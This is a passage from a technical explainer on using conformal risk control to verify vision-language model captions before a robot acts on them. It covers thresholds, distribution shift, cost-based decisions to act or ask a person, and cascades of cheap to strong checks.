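In the simplest version, the loss is 1 when the software accepts a wrong caption and 0 otherwise. Let $\lambda$ be the confidence score a caption needs for acceptance, and let $k(\lambda)$ be the number of wrong captions accepted among $n$ labelled ones. For this loss, the general formula in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) becomes

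$$\hat\lambda=\inf\Big\{\lambda:\frac{k(\lambda)+1}{n+1}\le\alpha\Big\}$$

With a calibration set of 400 labelled captions and a limit $\alpha$ of 5%, the threshold may let through up to 19 wrong captions, because (19 + 1)/(400 + 1) is just under 5%. The next caption then has at most a 5% chance of being both wrong and accepted. According to the theorem in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), this chance is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new captions, so it can be higher than 5% for a particular calibration set.

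The limit is a percentage of all captions, including rejected ones, so if the software rejects half of them, up to 10% of those it accepts could be wrong.

Limiting the error rate among accepted captions is harder, because a stricter threshold can raise it. If one of ten accepted captions is wrong and a stricter threshold removes a correct one, the error rate rises from 10% to about 11%. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that the simple method can miss its target badly when a stricter threshold can increase the loss. The confidence limits that Xu and colleagues use avoid this problem.

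### Results on captions

Gomes, Martins and Zerva (2025), in *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration*, applied this approach to CLIPScore. They hid words in a caption one group at a time and treated a word as suspect if the score rose without it. They set a threshold that aimed to keep false alarms to 20% of the flags. False alarms made up 20.2% of the flags on FOIL, the set of captions with one swapped noun, and 18.6% on a similar set with less familiar objects.

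The false-alarm rate was therefore close to its target, but the smaller CLIP model located the wrong word in only 40% of FOIL's faulty captions, and a larger one in 51%. Many of FOIL's captions are deliberately wrong, so if the same threshold were used on a set where most captions are right, a larger share of the flagged captions would be false alarms.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models*, built a filter called ConfLVLM that splits a description into claims, scores each one with CLIP, and deletes those below a threshold. They set the threshold with 400 labelled images, aiming for at least 90% of the filtered descriptions to contain no errors. For LLaVA-1.5, the filter deleted 95.3% of the false claims. According to the abstract, this cut the error rate of claims from 87.8% to 10.0%, but in the results section, 87.8%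 is the share of whole descriptions with an error.

The guarantee counts an empty description as correct, and ConfLVLM produced many empty descriptions. *IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) compared ConfLVLM's CLIP score with the probability that the model that wrote a claim answers "Yes" when asked whether the claim is true. The table shows three of the paper's five models.

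| Captioner | Score | False claims deleted | Deleted claims that were false | Descriptions left empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP | 95.3% | 34.3% | 57% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | "Yes" probability | 97.4% | 41.4% | 25% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | CLIP | 93.6% | 15.7% | 51% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | "Yes" probability | 94.0% | 18.0% | 13% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | CLIP | 94.3% | 8.1% | 30% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | "Yes" probability | 79.4% | 11.6% | 0% |

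The fourth column shows the base-rate effect in real data. For Qwen3-VL, the CLIP filter deleted about eleven true claims for each false one, compared with about two for LLaVA-1.5.

Even the LLaVA-1.5 result is worse than it looks. Li and colleagues also deleted claims at random, and the scores from that test imply that about a third of LLaVA-1.5's claims were false. If so, the filter did hardly better than chance, since 34% of the claims it deleted were false, and it must have deleted about nine-tenths of all the claims to meet its target.

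Random labelling mistakes also make the threshold too strict, so many captions are discarded. When Atabuzzaman and colleagues reversed 5% of the calibration labels at random, the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions that the "Yes" method left empty rose from 25% to 53.5%. Labellers who consistently overlook one kind of error could make the threshold too loose, which is more dangerous.

### When the room or website changes

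All of these guarantees assume that new captions are exchangeable with the labelled ones, meaning that shuffling the two together would not change their statistics. This assumption fails in a new room that is darker, more cluttered or full of unfamiliar objects, or on a website with a different style of icon.

The guarantee can fail even when the detector works as well as before, if more of the captions are wrong. Suppose a robot moves from a room where 6.5% of its captions are wrong to one where 25% are. With the detector from the first example and the same threshold, the error rate among accepted captions rises from 1.7% to 7.7%.

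*ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) measures how new buildings affect navigation agents. Its method gives the agent a set of possible moves at each step, with a guarantee that the right move stays in the set for the whole route. When the calibration and test routes came from the same pool, the average result was within 0.2 percentage points of the target. When calibrated in familiar buildings and tested in new ones, the method missed the target for five of six combinations of agent and dataset.

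An acceptable average can also include a complete failure on one kind of object. Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, calibrated CLIP and two similar models on photographs and tested them on sketches. The target was for each model's list of candidate labels to include the right one 90% of the time, and the lists did so about 86% of the time. But for 10% to 12% of the classes the figure was below 70%, and for the worst class it was zero. Results on photographs gave almost no indication of which classes would fail. Similarly, a robot's captions could meet a 5% error limit overall even if every caption of a dumbbell is wrong.

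Software can check for some of these changes without new labels by ranking each new caption's score among the calibration scores. If nothing has changed, the ranks should spread evenly, so a run of unusually low ranks is a warning. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) suggests a running test of this kind. The test would miss errors in a room where the captioner is confidently wrong, because the scores would look normal.

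Atabuzzaman and colleagues note that a new version of the model needs a new calibration. Gomes and colleagues warn that a threshold set on long captions is too strict for short ones, so thresholds set on detailed VLM descriptions would not suit BLIP's short captions.

### Acting or holding back

The acceptable error rate depends on the action. If $p$ is the probability that the caption is wrong, $C$ is the cost of acting on a wrong caption, and $A$ is the cost of doing nothing, the agent should act only when

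$$p\,C\le A, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p\le \frac{A}{C}$$

Suppose a tidying robot has stored the caption "an empty cardboard box". If the robot leaves the box where it is, the penalty is 1, because someone else has to deal with it.

Carrying the box to another room is a reversible action. If the box turns out to be full of someone's papers, the owner has to fetch it back, which counts as a loss of 3. The robot should act if $p$ is at most 1/3. Captions that pass the check are good enough to act on from either captioner. With the better captioner, only 22% of flagged captions are wrong, so the robot can act on those too and doesn't need to run the check.

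The robot could also take an irreversible action, such as putting the box in a compactor. Destroying the papers has a loss of 200, so the robot should act on a caption only if $p$, the chance that the caption is wrong, is at most 0.5%. Neither captioner meets this limit, since 7.7% and 1.7% of their accepted captions are wrong.

The software should therefore store the caption with its estimated error probability and apply the limit when the robot proposes an action. A single decision on the caption when the robot first sees the box would be wrong for one of the two actions. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) uses this kind of rule for agents' stored memories and adds a separate limit on the chance of serious harm. Finding the mistake after the compactor has run doesn't help, and *AgentAbstain* (2026) makes the same point about agents whose critical actions can't be undone.

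Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, adds a third choice, asking a person. The system decides whether a robot should execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse. Executing an unsafe instruction costs 20, asking about it costs 2, and asking about a clear instruction costs 1. If $q$ is the probability that the instruction is clear and the only alternative is that it is unsafe, executing is best when

$$20(1-q)<q+2(1-q), \qquad\text{so}\qquad q>\tfrac{18}{19}$$

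For an instruction that might be impossible but not dangerous, the mistake costs 3, asking costs 1, and the limit falls to 2/3.

These rules need real probabilities. A judge's score of 95 out of 100 can't be read as a 5% chance of error until such scores have been compared with labelled results. Counting a model's repeated answers is no substitute. If a model answers "clear" ten times out of ten, the standard correction of adding half a vote to each of the four possible answers gives a probability of 10.5/12, or 87.5%, which is below 18/19 (about 94.7%). For two of the six model configurations that Derner tested, a system that relied only on votes never executed a clear instruction.

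CATWAY combined the votes with scores for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk, using 432 labelled household instructions. Its average penalty on new household instructions was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for asking the model directly, telling it the penalties, or letting it plan without a check. In new kinds of workplace, its penalty was clearly lower in only half of the comparisons. The tests used written scenes and instructions, so they don't measure how well the system handles wrong captions.

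Another check is worth running if its cost plus the expected cost afterwards is lower than the expected cost of deciding now. For the compactor, with $p$ at 1.7%, acting now has an expected cost of 3.4 and leaving the box costs 1. A second automatic check that costs 0.1, has the same 80% and 20% rates as the first, and makes mistakes independently of it would bring the total expected cost to 0.99, barely less than leaving the box. Asking a reliable person at a cost of 0.5 would bring the total to about 0.52.

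### Alternatives to rejection

When software is unsure of an object's exact kind, it can use a vaguer word, such as "vehicle" instead of "car". *Natural Vocabulary Emerges from Free-Form Annotations* (2019) tested the reverse, making general labels more specific. The specific label was right 83.6% of the time overall, and 95% of the time in the half of cases where the method was most confident. A general word only helps if the difference doesn't matter to the task. "Exercise equipment" is true of both a foam roller and a dumbbell, but doesn't show which one a robot can push. Scoring should therefore rank a general answer below a correct specific one but above a wrong one, as *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification* (2026) does. Adding "possibly" is a worse option, because Hsu and colleagues found that hedged mentions were the hardest kind to stop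 detectors from flagging.

When LLaVA-1.5 was unsure of a claim, Xu and colleagues had it examine five zoomed-in parts of the image. They scored each claim by taking its average log probability with the image and subtracting its average log probability with a blank one. If a close-up gave a higher log probability than the full image, they used the close-up's value instead. In captions that LLaVA wrote itself, 20.6% of the tested objects were absent from the image. With a guaranteed error limit of 10%, the method accepted 34% of the claims, compared with 24% without zooming. With a limit of 5%, neither version could accept any.

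The threshold has to be set using scores that already include the close-ups, because taking the highest of several scores raises the scores of false claims too. With the old threshold, the error rate exceeded the limit in all 300 trials. Zooming in on a robot's 89-pixel crop would add no detail, so the robot would have to move closer.

Asking BLIP-2 to reconsider its caption is unlikely to help much, so a stronger model is probably a better choice for the second check. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) tested whether models could tell that an image was unrelated to a question. BLIP-2 was in a group of weaker models that were right only 25% to 55% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 were among the models that did well with the same prompt.

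An uncertain caption can be sent to a person. In a simulation by Feliren and colleagues, a navigation agent asked for help whenever its set of possible moves was too large. It reached its goal 71.2% of the time without help, 76.9% when it asked at 6.4% of steps, 91.1% at 32.3%, and 98.8% at 68.7%. Extra questions helped much less once the agent was already asking often. A real deployment would probably gain less, because the helper was software that always gave the right answer and the researchers tried the different size limits on the test buildings.

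### Cheap checks first

A sensible order is to start with the checks that cost almost nothing and pass on only the captions they can't settle:

1. Look for repetition, non-words and web boilerplate in the text.
2. Use the word probabilities that the captioner has already computed.
3. Ask a judge model from a different family about the uncertain captions.
4. Get another view, or check the caption claim by claim if part of it is worth keeping.
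5. Ask a person if the action is costly enough.

Each step needs two thresholds, one for accepting a caption and one for rejecting it. Captions that score between them go to the next step. Rejecting every caption that any check flags would discard too many correct ones. If four checks each wrongly flagged 10% of correct captions, and their errors were independent, together they would reject 34% of correct captions.

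Early acceptance also has a weakness, because a confidently wrong caption could pass step 2 and never reach the judge. Before an irreversible action, the software should skip the early exits and use the strongest check available.

Xu and colleagues tested part of such a sequence. In their main experiment, on statements about objects in COCO photographs, the method gave LLaVA-1.5 close-ups only when a claim's first score was borderline. This took about two extra looks per claim, instead of the five needed when it always zoomed in. With a guaranteed error limit of 10%, the method accepted 32% of the claims, compared with 22% when it always zoomed in and 23% when it never did. With a limit of 5%, it accepted only 6%, compared with 14% without zooming. The drop came from having to choose the borderline range as well as the threshold, which meant trying more settings on the same labelled data.

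That experiment covered only whether an object was present. Li et al. and Atabuzzaman et al. combined claim splitting, a single score and a calibrated threshold, also on whole images. Derner combined several scores with costs and a question to a person, but for instructions rather than captions. None of them tested the five steps together on BLIP's captions of crops. A developer who builds the full sequence therefore has to run the labelled captions through all of it and measure the errors at the end. Thresholds set separately for each step would not account for the changing mix of captions, since the judge receives only those that the earlier checks could not settle.
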